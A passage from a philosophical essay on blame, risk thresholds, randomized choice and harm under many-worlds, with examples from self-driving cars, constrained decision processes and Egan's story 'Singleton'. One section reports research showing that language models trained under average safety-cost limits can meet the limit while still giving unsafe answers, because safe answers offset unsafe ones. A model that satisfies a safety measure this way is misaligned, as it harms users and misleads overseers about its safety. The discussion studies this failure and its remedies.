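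Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a measure of responsibility based on how much each person's move raises the chance of the unfair result. They assume that none of the responsibility falls on chance, so if A uses the die and the result is unfair, A is fully responsible. That seems ethically right, but the participants were more lenient. In *Why Blame?*, Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) found that people also blame others for events they aren't responsible for. Punishment in experiments is therefore a poor guide to who deserves it.

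Later experiments on delegating to machines have given mixed results. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 participants solve puzzles and then choose whether another person's pay would depend on their own answers or on those of a delegate. The delegate was a person for some participants and an equally accurate algorithm for others. The people whose pay was at stake could reward or fine the decision-maker. When the algorithm failed, they gave the decision-maker an average reward of 12.96 units, compared with 8.53 when the decision-maker's own work failed, a statistically significant difference. With a human delegate, the corresponding averages were 8.26 and 7.29, and the difference was not significant.

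Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment. But they report separate tests for the algorithm and the human delegate, and the p-values imply that the two effects differ by only about 1.3 standard errors. The study is therefore weak evidence that delegating to a machine helps people evade punishment more than delegating to a person does. Their algorithm also solved puzzles rather than choosing at random, as a quantum die would.

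A device that gives instructions may reduce a person's blame even less. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), participants punished selfish decision-makers equally whether they had followed advice from an AI system or from a person, but saw those who followed the AI system as more responsible. This fits the view that a person who follows an instruction is still responsible for the decision, although the experiments did not involve choices about killing.

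### Drawing lots in a self-driving car

Some writers propose random choice because it is fair, which is a more respectable reason than avoiding blame. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) considers a self-driving car that can't avoid killing either one pedestrian or two. Saving the larger number treats the lone pedestrian's life as something to trade for the others, which laws in several countries prohibit. A random draw discriminates against nobody. A person in an emergency couldn't make a fair draw in time, but a car could, and others could check its program afterwards.

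They tested how people feel about this in three studies with 935 participants. In the first, a decider could cancel one person's earnings, cancel two people's earnings or let a computer choose with equal probability. When the money was real, 46% of 50 deciders randomized and 48% cancelled the one person's earnings. When it was hypothetical, 35% of 52 randomized. In an online survey about the car, 31% of 389 Americans wanted it to choose at random, while 68% wanted it to kill one pedestrian to save two. In a hospital case with one specialist and two patients, where it was unclear whom a utilitarian would save, 51% of 372 chose a random draw.

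People might randomize merely to avoid making a decision. To test this, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked another 72 participants to rate the deciders' choices. Half gave the randomizers the highest moral score, and the team concluded that moral considerations explained the choice to randomize. The ratings show that many people admire a random choice, but the deciders may have had different motives from the raters.

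A random choice can also lead to more deaths. The table compares the even draw with saving the pair and with a weighted lottery. In the weighted lottery, the car picks one of the three pedestrians at random and saves everyone on that person's side.

| Policy | Average deaths | Risk to the lone pedestrian | Risk to each of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the pair | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Even draw | 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
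| Weighted lottery | 1.33 | 67% | 33% |

The weight-based rule favours saving the pair, and the any-branch rule forbids all three policies. A defender of the even draw has to think that equal chances justify an extra half a death on average. The draw is easier to defend when equal numbers are at risk on each side, because it then doesn't raise the average number of deaths.

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, instead favours a policy that a car should not swerve to avoid somebody in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. This would make a draw unnecessary in many cases, though not when the car must leave the road on one side or the other. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* objects to the whole debate, arguing that such dilemmas distract engineers from morally far more important design choices.

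None of these proposals depends on quantum physics. But if many-worlds is true, replacing the pseudorandom number with a quantum bit would mean that each side survives in branches of equal total weight, instead of just having an equal chance of survival. That may appeal to people who care about fairness between the two sides. The average number of deaths is still 1.5, and the manufacturer is still responsible for them. Its engineers conditionally intend to hit whichever side the draw selects, and they can defend that intention only by arguing that the draw is a fair response to a danger the car can't avoid.

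### If imposing a risk is already harming

The essay *The Physics of Harm* (December 2025) rejects the distinction between risking harm and causing it. It is part of Axio, a philosophical framework that accepts many-worlds and defines harm as a reduction in a person's viable futures. On this view, a 20% chance of death is 0.20 of a real death, spread across the person's later branches, and attempted, negligent and completed harm differ only in size. Anyone who imposes a risk on someone without their consent has therefore already harmed them, whatever happens in a given branch.

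The one-roll captor therefore can't defend himself by pointing out that you survived. He took away 35/36 of your future when he started the process, so he has done the same harm in every branch. This matches the weight-based rule and explains why he deserves severe punishment even after a double six.

The essay's principles conflict when applied to the thousand-roll captor. Under one of them, it is wrong to worsen another person's futures without consent, so he would be wrong to impose even a risk of 10⁻¹⁵⁵⁶. But the essay also classes negligible changes as "friction", without defining an upper limit. If the captor's risk counts as friction, so does the risk from the morning drive, and the principles no longer distinguish between an accident and a plan to kill. Locking you up can still count as wrong under these principles, because captivity cuts off your options in every branch.

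The essay measures harm by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If your chance of dying in the next hour would have been b, and the captor raises it to p, the divergence in bits is

D = p log₂(p/b) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − b))

For b = one in a million, the one-roll captor scores about 19.2 bits and the thousand-roll captor about 10⁻³¹⁰⁷. But the formula depends too much on b. If you were so ill that your chance of dying in the next hour was one in 1,000, the one-roll captor would score only 9.5 bits, implying that killing you would be half as bad. A simple sum of lost weight gives nearly the same answer for both values of b, about 0.97.

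Equating risk with harm also fails when the uncertainty is about a fixed but unknown fact. Suppose a captor wires a gun to go off unless two distant, uncomputed digits of pi match a pair he has chosen. You have a 99% chance of dying. But if the digits match, they match in every branch, so by the essay's definition he has taken away none of your future and done you no harm beyond the captivity. Yet he was as reckless, and as willing to kill you, as a captor who used quantum dice. We can condemn both men for the danger as they understood it when they acted, without knowing whether you died in another branch.

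## Splitting a forbidden harm into permitted chances

A rule against causing harm that tolerates small risks might permit a large harm divided into many small risks. An agent could repeatedly impose the largest risk the rule allows, or impose it on many people at once. Whether the rule permits this depends on how it applies to acts that only might cause harm.

### From certain harms to risky ones

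In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach imagines that torturing one innocent child would secure a whole society's happiness. An absolute constraint forbids the torture, however many people would benefit. But it doesn't settle what we should do if an act would bring the same benefit with only some risk of causing the torture.

One rule would forbid any act with a positive probability of violating the constraint, but like the any-branch rule, it would forbid practically everything. At the other extreme, a rule could forbid only acts that are certain to violate the constraint. That would forbid almost nothing, because we are rarely certain what an act will cause. The obvious compromise is to forbid any act whose probability of violating the constraint is higher than some threshold t.

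Any particular threshold looks arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why a 27% risk of breaking a promise should be acceptable when a 28% risk is forbidden, and tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle of rational choice. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but would rather go to a game. Keeping a promise has a value of +∞ and breaking one −∞. If you made no promise, painting is worth 5 and the game 20. If p is the probability that you promised, painting has a probability p of being worth at least 20, and the game has a probability 1 − p. Painting is also more likely to be worth at least 5 and more likely to be worth +∞, so it dominates the game once p reaches 1/2.

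This argument shows only that the threshold can't be higher than 50%. As Tarsney recognizes, a judge should still worry about a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. The argument gives no reason to prefer a threshold of 1% to one of 2%.

### A hundred permitted acts

Let the threshold be 1%, and suppose that a device kills a bystander with a probability of exactly 1%. The rule permits one use of it. If the agent uses it on 100 different bystanders, with independent results, the probability that at least one of them dies is

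1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634

| Uses | Chance of at least one death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 5 |

The rule permits each use of the device on its own, but a written plan to use it even twice exceeds the threshold. The verdict therefore depends on whether we describe the agent as performing many acts or carrying out one plan.

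Lee-Stronach proves that this problem affects any rule that judges an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities, without comparing it to the alternatives. Suppose that such a rule meets these conditions:

- It gives a verdict on every act.
- It permits some acts that might violate the constraint.
- It forbids some acts that are not certain to violate it.
- It gives the same verdict on morally equivalent acts.

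Suppose also that the moral importance of one risk doesn't depend on which other risks the agent runs. If the rule permits each act in a series, it must then permit the series, because the series is just the same acts under another description. But with enough acts, the series becomes as risky as something the rule forbids, so the rule must both permit and forbid the series. Replacing the probability threshold with a fixed limit on expected harm per act doesn't help, because the proof also covers such limits.

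One might object to the additional assumption because permission to run one risk may not extend to somebody who has already run 99. This objection seems reasonable, but a rule that takes the previous 99 risks into account no longer judges each act by itself.

A fixed threshold also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, gives the example of an AI system that must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction. The threshold forbids both, but it is crucial that the system choose the thousand deaths. Lee-Stronach also proves a general version of this result.

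### Putting the right before the good

Lee-Stronach's proposed solution is to compare the available acts while limiting how far good results can make up for wrongdoing. One version ranks acts by their expected rightness (how well they avoid violating constraints) and considers the good they do only to break ties. This version gives the same verdict on 100 uses of the device whether we judge them individually or together. If leaving the device alone is safer, every use is wrong. It also requires an agent with only bad options to choose the least wrongful one. But because the slightest difference in risk outweighs any amount of good, it would forbid driving to hospital if staying at home were a little safer for other people.

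A milder version caps the value of good done at the risk of wrongdoing. For example, a killing might count as −100, and the good that accompanies a possible killing for at most 10, however many people benefit. The risk of killing then counts as −100p, where p is its probability. No benefit can justify a risk above 10%, but a large enough benefit can justify a smaller risk.

Lee-Stronach argues that this version also avoids the conflict between single acts and series, but that seems to require applying the bound to the whole series. Suppose each use of the device does good worth 2 and has a moral disvalue of 1. Each use looks permissible by itself, but 100 uses have a disvalue of 100 and can do good worth at most 10. If the bound covers all the uses together, it limits the total risk the agent may take, and the agent has to stop before the tenth use.

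Lee-Stronach explains why good should be bounded by appealing to the idea, found in Kant, that doing good has its full moral value only if the agent respects other people. The happiness someone produces by torturing a child does little or nothing to justify the torture. Someone who thinks that each extra person helped matters as much as the last will not accept this.

### Two skiers and one bullet

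In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) present the problem through a case about two skiers. In Tarsney's retelling, the skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes, and each is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The constraint lets you kill a deliberate attacker but not an innocent person who is unaware of the danger, and you don't know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

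Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91² ≈ 17%, so you may not shoot both. Jackson and Smith add that you might be a good enough shot to kill both with a single bullet. It would be absurd for the constraint to permit killing them with two bullets but forbid killing them with one.

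Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the threshold by basing the constraint on what each individual can object to. Each skier can object to his own 9% chance of being killed while innocent. Shooting the other skier does not increase that chance, however many bullets you use, so you may shoot both.

On this view, it matters who bears the risks. If an agent uses the 1% device 100 times on the same bystander, that person faces a 63% chance of death and can object to the whole series. If the agent uses it once on each of 100 people, nobody bears a risk above 1%, so the threshold permits the series.

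### One victim out of a thousand

The same defence of the threshold has a more troubling consequence when it is certain that exactly one person will die. Suppose a quantum device picks one of 1,000 people, with equal weights, and kills whoever it picks. Each person dies in branches with a total weight of 0.001, a tenth of the 1% threshold, but somebody dies in every branch.

| Rule | Verdict on the device |
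|---|---|
| 1% threshold for each person's death | Permitted |
| 1% threshold for anybody's death | Forbidden, since the probability is 100% |
| Ban on certain death, applied to each person | Permitted |
| Ban on certain death, applied to the group | Forbidden |
| Weight-based rule with a limit below one death | Forbidden |
| Branch-counting | Forbidden, since every branch contains a death |
| Survival-conditioned, if the victim must survive | Permitted, since each person's sum is 0 |
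| Survival-conditioned, if any survivor will do | One death, as under the weight-based rule |
| Any-branch | Forbidden |

The weight-based rule catches the scheme because it adds up the harm to everyone:

H = 1,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 1 death

Dividing the risk among more people makes each person's share smaller but leaves this total unchanged. By contrast, a threshold t on each person's risk permits up to t × N deaths among N people. With a 1% threshold, an agent could kill 80 million out of 8 billion people.

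Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that if we ignore improbable possibilities, our conclusions depend on how we divide the possibilities up. In this case, "Ann dies" has a probability of 0.001, as does the death of each of the other 999 people. Grouped together as "one of the thousand dies", the same events have a probability of 1.

A defender of individual objections could point to the health service's million leg operations, which also seemed acceptable although they were sure to harm someone. But those patients stood to benefit and nobody intended to injure them, whereas the device benefits none of the thousand people and its builder intends it to kill. These differences might justify forbidding the device, but they have nothing to do with the size of each person's risk. A threshold for individual risks therefore needs a further principle, such as a limit on total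 harm or a ban on intentional killing.

### Spending a harm budget on a biased coin

A limit on total expected harm stops the 1,000-person scheme but can give an agent a reason to randomize. Suppose that a harmless policy earns 4 and a harmful one earns 10 while causing 1 unit of harm, and that expected harm must not exceed 0.05. If the agent can't randomize, only the harmless policy is available. If it chooses the harmful policy with probability x, it earns on average

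4(1 − x) + 10x = 4 + 6x

and causes an expected harm of x. It does best to use the whole budget by setting x = 0.05, for average earnings of 4.3.

An agent that only maximized expected value would have no reason to randomize, because a mixture of two policies can't have a higher expected value than the better one. Randomizing helps here because the limit on harm falls between the two policies' levels of harm.

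Penalizing harm instead of limiting it doesn't reliably produce the same behaviour. With a penalty of 6 per unit of harm, the harmful policy is worth 10 − 6 = 4, the same as the harmless one, so the agent has no reason to choose the harmful policy 5% of the time rather than never or always. With any other penalty, it strictly prefers one policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a post on a machine-learning blog, shows that, in general, even the best possible penalty doesn't pick out the right mixture.

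### How many choices need a coin

Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step, the agent is in one of several states and chooses an action. The state and action determine the agent's immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state. A *constrained* Markov decision process also limits the average or expected amount of one or more undesirable quantities, such as harm.

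Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied how to maximize long-run average reward under a single limit on average cost. Under their conditions, at least one optimal policy either never randomizes or chooses between two fixed policies by tossing a biased coin at each step. They strengthened this result in a note added before publication, showing that the agent needs to randomize in at most one state, and only between two actions there.

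*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* extends this to K limits, where an agent never needs to randomize in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar result for rewards that count for less the later they come. With M limits, the agent needs at most M actions beyond the one per state it would use without randomizing. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) applies a bound of this kind, from a 1999 book by Altman, to trials that assign treatments partly at random.

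The bound comes from linear programming. Let x(s, a) be the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a. Average reward and average harm are weighted sums of these shares. With S states and K limits, the shares have to satisfy S + K independent conditions, so some best solution has at most S + K shares above zero. If the agent visits every state, it takes at least one action in each, which accounts for S of these shares and leaves at most K extra actions to randomize over.

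The theorem doesn't imply that a harm budget leads mainly to small chances of harm. An agent facing thousands of kinds of decision under a single budget might cause harm with certainty in those where it gains the most by doing so, avoid harm in most others, and randomize in only one.

The paper on multiple constraints shows that, with a single limit on long-run average cost, alternating between policies on a fixed schedule can work as well as tossing a coin. In the example above, the agent could choose the harmful policy on every twentieth occasion. Average harm would still be 0.05 and average earnings 4.3, but the person affected on each of those occasions would be certain to suffer. A limit on average harm therefore permits deliberate, scheduled harm as readily as it permits randomized harm.

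### Safe answers that pay for unsafe ones

Developers of language models have used similar limits in training. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) describes methods that train a model to score highly for helpfulness while keeping a learned measure of safety problems below a threshold. It argues that this gives a stronger guarantee than training a model to avoid answers with low scores. But the strength of the guarantee depends on whether the threshold applies to every answer or only to the average across answers.

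Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show what can go wrong with an average. In the methods they criticize, a separate model assigns each answer a cost, which is zero or less if the answer is safe and positive if it is unsafe. Training then requires an average cost of zero or less. In their example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is

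(−10 + 5) ÷ 2 = −2.5

so the model meets the limit, although one of its two answers is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

In the 5% example, harm was never negative, so a budget of zero would have ruled out the harmful policy completely. But when safe answers can score below zero, even a budget of zero leaves room for harm. A harm constraint shouldn't work this way, because being exceptionally careful with one stranger doesn't entitle anyone to injure another.

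The problem also appeared in training. Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average harm score was already within the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Penalizing each unsafe answer separately reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Their method replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so that safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones. In the example, the costs become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. In theory, reducing this average to zero would make every answer safe according to the cost model. In practice, they describe finding a language model that achieves this as extremely difficult, if not impossible, and claim only that their method makes answers safer for nearly all prompts. They tested it on models with about 3 and 7 billion parameters, so their results don't show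 how well it would work in the largest models.

Adding more limits on averages doesn't remove the problem. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) allows several measures of safety, each with its own threshold, but each threshold still applies to an expected value. Separate limits might stop polite answers from offsetting dangerous advice, but good answers about medicines could still offset a dangerous one.

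### Running totals, strict limits and second looks

The simplest way to deal with repeated risks is to give each agent a cumulative risk budget. If the budget is 5%, five uses of the 1% device exhaust it, whether or not anyone has died. The agent then can't split a forbidden risk into a series of permitted ones, provided that the budget never resets and that the agent can't recruit others with fresh budgets. To stop the 1,000-person scheme as well, the budget has to add up the risks to everybody. The drawback of a lifetime budget is that somebody who has used it up on ordinary driving would be forbidden to take even a small risk in an emergency.

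A stricter repair requires every case to meet the limit, so that safe cases can't make up for harmful ones. Peng and colleagues aim for this with language models. But if "every case" means every possible outcome, the repair becomes the any-branch rule and forbids nearly everything. The repair is more practical for a model's answers than for a car journey, because developers can try to judge an answer's harm before anyone reads it.

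Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, propose an intermediate repair: the agent applies the limit again whenever it learns something. In their example, a rover can cross a cave by either of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks would cause damage of 10. Tunnel B is known to be clear. Tunnel A's expected damage is therefore 5, which is exactly the limit.

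Before choosing, the rover receives a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, the expected damage in A rises to 8; if it reports none, the figure falls to 2. The two reports are equally likely, so a rover that always takes A still has an average of

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5

Under a limit that applies only at the start, the best policy is to enter A even after a warning of rocks. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The rover doesn't toss a coin, so banning randomized policies wouldn't prevent this behavior.

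Their repair adds the expected harm of the acts already performed to the expected harm of those still to come, and requires the sum to stay within the limit at every point the agent might reach. Under this rule, the rover has to take tunnel B after a warning of rocks. They also prove that if any policy meets the limits under such a rule, at least one of the best policies never randomizes. If an agent may randomize between two actions, each must be acceptable once it has been selected, so the agent loses nothing by choosing the better one outright. In the earlier example, the harmful policy causes 1 unit of harm, far above the limit of 0.05, so the agent must choose the harmless policy and earn 4 instead of 4.3.

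The table compares the repairs, using a limit of 0.05 for all of them and counting each harm as one unit. In the last row, the agent acts only after reading a random result.

| Rule | 100 uses of the 1% device | One of 1,000 people killed | Harmful policy chosen 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each person's risk from each act | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Cumulative budget for everyone | Stops after 5 uses | Forbidden | Permitted once |
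| No harm in any outcome | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Limit applied again after the result | Forbids carrying out a fatal result | Forbids killing the person picked | Forbids carrying out a harmful result |

Applying the limit again works only if the agent still has a decision to make. An automatic device kills without a further decision, and an agent could also arrange never to learn the result. We therefore need both a limit on total harm, which stops an agent from setting up the 1,000-person device, and a fresh check, which stops an agent from acting on the device's result. Even together, these permit one use of an automatic device with a 5% chance of harm. Forbidding the use of such a device for profit requires either considering the agent's reasons or setting a lower limit.

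### Quantum and ordinary lotteries

These calculations would give the same figures with ordinary dice as with a quantum source, and the theorem about constrained decision processes holds wherever the random numbers come from.

Using a fixed but unknown fact instead of quantum randomness can matter if a rule limits branch weight rather than the probability an agent assigns. Suppose three uncomputed digits of pi pick the victim from people numbered 000 to 999. We would still give each person a 0.001 chance of dying, but one of them would die in every branch and the others in none. A rule against any person dying in more than 1% of the branch weight would therefore forbid this device, even though nobody knows who the victim is. The rule would permit the quantum version, in which each person dies in only 0.1% of the weight, so an agent who wants to kill someone without breaking the rule should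 prefer the quantum device.

This difference doesn't depend on many-worlds, because someone who believes in a single, truly random world can also distinguish a person who has a 0.001 chance of being picked from one already picked by a digit of pi. In both versions, the agent knows beforehand that one of the thousand will die, so the rule seems to be at fault for treating the two versions differently.

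Many-worlds changes what the agent who performs the 100 acts can hope for. If there is only one world, there is about a 37% chance that nobody will die. If many-worlds is true and quantum events settle the results, people are certain to die in branches with about 63% of the weight. The 1,000-person scheme never offered such hope, because even an agent who rejects many-worlds knows that the device will kill someone. Many-worlds makes the other 999 people, who might have been picked, real victims in other branches. This raises the same question as Price's clinic, whether we may discount victims in branches of such low weight.

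## Making a choice come out the same way in every branch

Instead of randomizing, a person troubled by victims in other branches could try to make the same choice in every branch. If the choice is good, no successor will have to live with the results of a worse one.

### Egan's shielded mind

In Greg Egan's science-fiction short story *Singleton* (2002), a student called Ben sees two men beating a kitchen worker in an alley. He starts to walk away, then turns back and helps to save the man. Nine years later he reads about an experiment that makes many-worlds vivid to him, and he suspects that in other branches he kept walking. He comes to see his happy life as won at the expense of less fortunate versions of himself. He can't change his own brain, but he can design a computer for a mind that makes the same choice in every branch. He and his partner Francine eventually raise an artificial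 daughter, Helen, whose mind runs on it.

Ben calls the computer a Qusp, short for "quantum singleton processor". In the middle of a calculation, a quantum computer can be in a superposition of several possible answers. If its surroundings interact with it then, they pick up a trace of each answer, and decoherence turns the answers into separate branches. The Qusp therefore calculates in short steps and isolates itself during each one. It takes in information or acts only once every quantum bit holds a definite 0 or 1, when there is only one answer for the surroundings to record. As extra protection, a second set of components uses more power whenever the main set uses less, so the total power use reveals nothing about the calculation.

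Ben demonstrates the device with a simulated mouse in a maze. With the shielding on, the mouse takes the same path in all 10,000 trials. With it off, the path varies, which is consistent with both random collapse and many-worlds. To distinguish between them, Ben uses a second quantum computer to represent the outside world and tests whether the two machines together are in a superposition of hundreds of paths. The test is imperfect. If the mouse had taken only one path, the machines would still pass about 1% of the time, so the chance of two passes in a row would be one in 10,000. The machines pass repeatedly. When Ben turns the shielding back on, the results are consistent with the mouse never splitting.

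Francine worries that she and Ben may be robbing their daughter, Helen, of "living a billion lives". Helen can have the shielding switched off, but as a teenager she refuses, accusing Ben of creating her to calm his own fears. Later, after an ordeal, she tells him she is glad to know what her choices are. She doesn't think she would feel any better knowing that another version of her had handled things well.

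### What still splits

In a newsgroup discussion in *Quarantine essay*, Egan (2008) explained that the Qusp doesn't collapse anything. If Helen threw a pair of dice, she would split into versions who together saw every possible result. But if somebody asked her to pick a number from 1 to 12, she would give the same answer in every branch that followed from the question. The device fixes only how she responds to what she has seen, so she could still use the dice as a loophole by resolving to hurt somebody only if she rolled a double six.

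The programmer Hal Finney doubted that anyone would need a Qusp. In *Morality and Many Worlds*, a message to an online discussion list, Finney (2002) argues that ordinary computers don't split either, because the same input always produces the same output unless someone adds a source of quantum randomness. Finney suspects that quantum noise does make our brains split, but a simulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would work just as well without splitting. Egan's explanation is largely consistent with this, since it describes the Qusp as in effect running a mind on a classical computer. Finney's account of ordinary computers is slightly too simple, because timing and server load can change a language model's answers, but engineers can now remove most of that variation.

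Finney's other, more serious objection is that a mind's surroundings keep splitting, and tiny differences in what the mind takes in can grow until it makes different choices in different branches.

For example, suppose a self-driving car brakes whenever its sensor measures a pedestrian as less than 20 metres away. The program is deterministic, but quantum noise makes the readings vary in a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre. If the pedestrian is 19 metres away, the reading is above 20 and the car doesn't brake in branches with about 2.3% of the total weight. Raising the threshold to 22 metres reduces this to about one part in a billion, but the car will also brake more often when it doesn't need to. An agent that wants to act the same way in every branch therefore needs a wide margin of safety as well as a noiseless processor.

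### Whether good choices come at another self's expense

Ben fears that life is a zero-sum game among his different versions. *Ethics in Many Worlds* includes among its "muddled thoughts" a similar worry that taking the wise option might make another self more likely to take the unwise one. Suppose a careless person would give in to a temptation in branches of weight 0.3, and making an effort reduces this to 0.1. The effort moves 0.2 of the weight from the worse choice to the better one and takes nothing away from the successors who still give in.

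Finney thinks the story mostly ignores measure, or branch weight. He says we should see a decision as changing the proportion of branches in which we do one thing or the other. A driver who speeds down a residential street and hits nobody has still reduced the measure of the lives of the children there, and Finney counts this as actual harm. Ben briefly reasons the same way when he realizes that being more determined to build the Qusp will make it real in more branches.

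The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) takes a much bleaker view, arguing that total reality is the same whatever we do, so preventing an evil only changes which branch we inhabit. At most, this leaves duties about an agent's own conduct, and perhaps not even those, depending on what many-worlds implies about personal identity. A constraint against causing harm might then survive even though the reasons for helping people had disappeared. But Pruss's argument seems to overlook branch weight. Even if the same kinds of outcome occur somewhere whatever we do, a careful driver's successors injure people in branches with far less total weight than a reckless driver's do. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued, in a message quoted in *Re: Parallel Universes* (Dai 2003), that if we can define the relative frequency of experiences, the balance of happy and unhappy ones still depends strongly on our choices.

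Many-worlds is deterministic, so Pruss could reply that the weights couldn't have been different either. But the same would be true in a deterministic world with only one history, and people there would still have good reason to brake for children.

Shortly after Finney's message, members of the same list discussed whether a rational person should take other branches into account. Wei Dai thought that rationality allowed it. May (2003), in *Quantum Decision Theory*, replied that branches have no causal effect on one another, so he would do his best in the only one he would ever know. May is right about branches that have already separated, so Ben can do nothing for the version of himself who left the alley. But a decision made now affects every branch that follows from it, so Ben can help Helen's future selves by building her a more reliable mind.

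### Whether an agent performs every option

Some people assume that many-worlds makes us do everything we might have done. *If physics is many worlds does ethics matter*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests that for every decision its writer has made, another version of the writer chose differently. The physicist Nicolas Gisin has used this idea to argue that many-worlds leaves no room for free will.

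Stoica (2024), in *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, replies that the only branches are those that can develop from the earlier quantum state, so they need not include every choice we can imagine. His example is Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea. Afterwards her state is

a × (wants coffee, drinks coffee) + b × (wants tea, drinks tea)

where |a|² + |b|² = 1. If Alice wants both drinks, she has one in each branch, and each successor gets what she wants. If she wants only coffee, b = 0 and there is no branch in which she chooses tea. Stoica adds that skilled action depends on keeping noise out. Leonardo and Shakespeare trained for years, and their precision protected their work from random disturbances.

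Stoica also speculates that free choices might help settle previously open details of the universe's initial state, but the point about Alice doesn't depend on this.

The claim that b is exactly zero seems too strong for a human being. Egan's Ben thinks a state of "pure, unshakeable resolve" is probably physically impossible, and Price noted that any intention may fail. The formula also leaves out the case where Alice wants coffee but picks up the tea by mistake. Still, these exceptions could have very little weight. If a conscientious person would commit a murder only in branches with a total weight of 10⁻¹², it is misleading to say that many-worlds forces them to do it.

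### Small errors that add up

An error that is rare in any one decision can still become common over a lifetime. Suppose quantum noise makes an agent break a harm rule in branches of weight 0.001 each time it makes a decision. After 1,000 independent decisions, the weight of the branches in which it has broken the rule at least once is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To keep this figure below 1%, the agent would have to reduce the error in each decision to about one in 100,000.

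One way to do this is to make each decision three times and follow the majority. If the errors are independent and each has a weight of ε, the majority is wrong with a weight of

3ε² − 2ε³

For ε = 0.001, this is about three in a million. After 1,000 decisions, the agent has broken the rule in branches with only 0.3% of the total weight. But the method only reduces errors caused by noise. An agent with a mistaken belief will probably reach the same wrong conclusion all three times.

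Under the weight-based rule, an agent should treat its own noise much as a careful surgeon treats a slight tremor. The agent doesn't intend the resulting harm, but it knows about the risk and should reduce it if it reasonably can. The same would be true in a single world, where 63% would be the chance that the agent breaks the rule at some point. The low probability of each error doesn't excuse the agent.

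### Making a mistake universal

Removing noise helps only if the agent's settled choice is the right one. Suppose exactly one of two options is harmful, and noise makes the agent depart from its settled choice in branches with a total weight of 0.001. The table gives the total weight of the branches in which the agent does harm.

| | Settled choice is harmless | Settled choice is harmful |
|---|---|---|
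| With noise | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Without noise | 0 | 1 |

If the agent has settled on the wrong option, removing the noise destroys the few branches in which an accident would have saved somebody. This is the argument for the hedge in reverse, since the agent gives up the benefits of uncorrelated outcomes. If q is its confidence that the settled choice is harmless, removing noise of weight ε changes the expected harm by

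(1 − 2q) × ε

With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, removing the noise lowers expected harm by 0.0008. At q = 1/2 it makes no difference, and below 1/2 the agent should switch to the other option rather than rely on noise to correct its choice. So removing noise never raises expected harm for an agent that chooses the option it considers safer and isn't overconfident.

Noise may also help an agent that faces the same kind of decision many times, because an accidental departure from a bad policy might reveal that the alternative is better. May suggests that doing something unexpected can help people solve problems, though he doesn't think other branches are needed to explain this. But an agent can get the same information more safely by testing its policies where failures hurt nobody.

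Parrack (2025), in *Avi Parrack's Shortform*, argues that a person's brain states diverge quickly between branches, but that a stable rule of conduct could still produce the same behaviour in many of them. Parrack suggests that an AI system could be designed to keep a principle such as honesty constant across branches, which might also help it cooperate with others. Because a rigid policy is brittle, Parrack would perhaps keep only the system's general method of making decisions constant and let its strategies adapt.

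Parrack measures consistency by redundancy, the number of separate parts of the environment that each carry a nearly complete record of something. Light scattering off a rock, for instance, leaves many records of where the rock is. This seems to be the wrong measure, because a branch of tiny weight can contain many records. If fifty people witness a murder, the records are highly redundant, but the killer may have spared the victim in nearly every other branch. A harm rule should instead use the total weight of the branches in which the agent keeps to its principle.

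### Pearce's caution and Vinding's reply

The philosopher David Pearce thinks many-worlds should make us far more careful. In *Quantum Ethics?*, an essay on the BLTC website first written in 2008, Pearce observes that we buy lottery tickets despite the odds but treat unlikely disasters as impossible. If many-worlds is true, these disasters do happen, in branches of low weight. Pearce therefore thinks we should drive "ultracautiously" and try to minimize the number of branches in which we injure anyone, although we can't reduce it to zero. Pearce also wants the whole world to reconsider which risks are acceptable, perhaps eventually with the help of quantum supercomputers.

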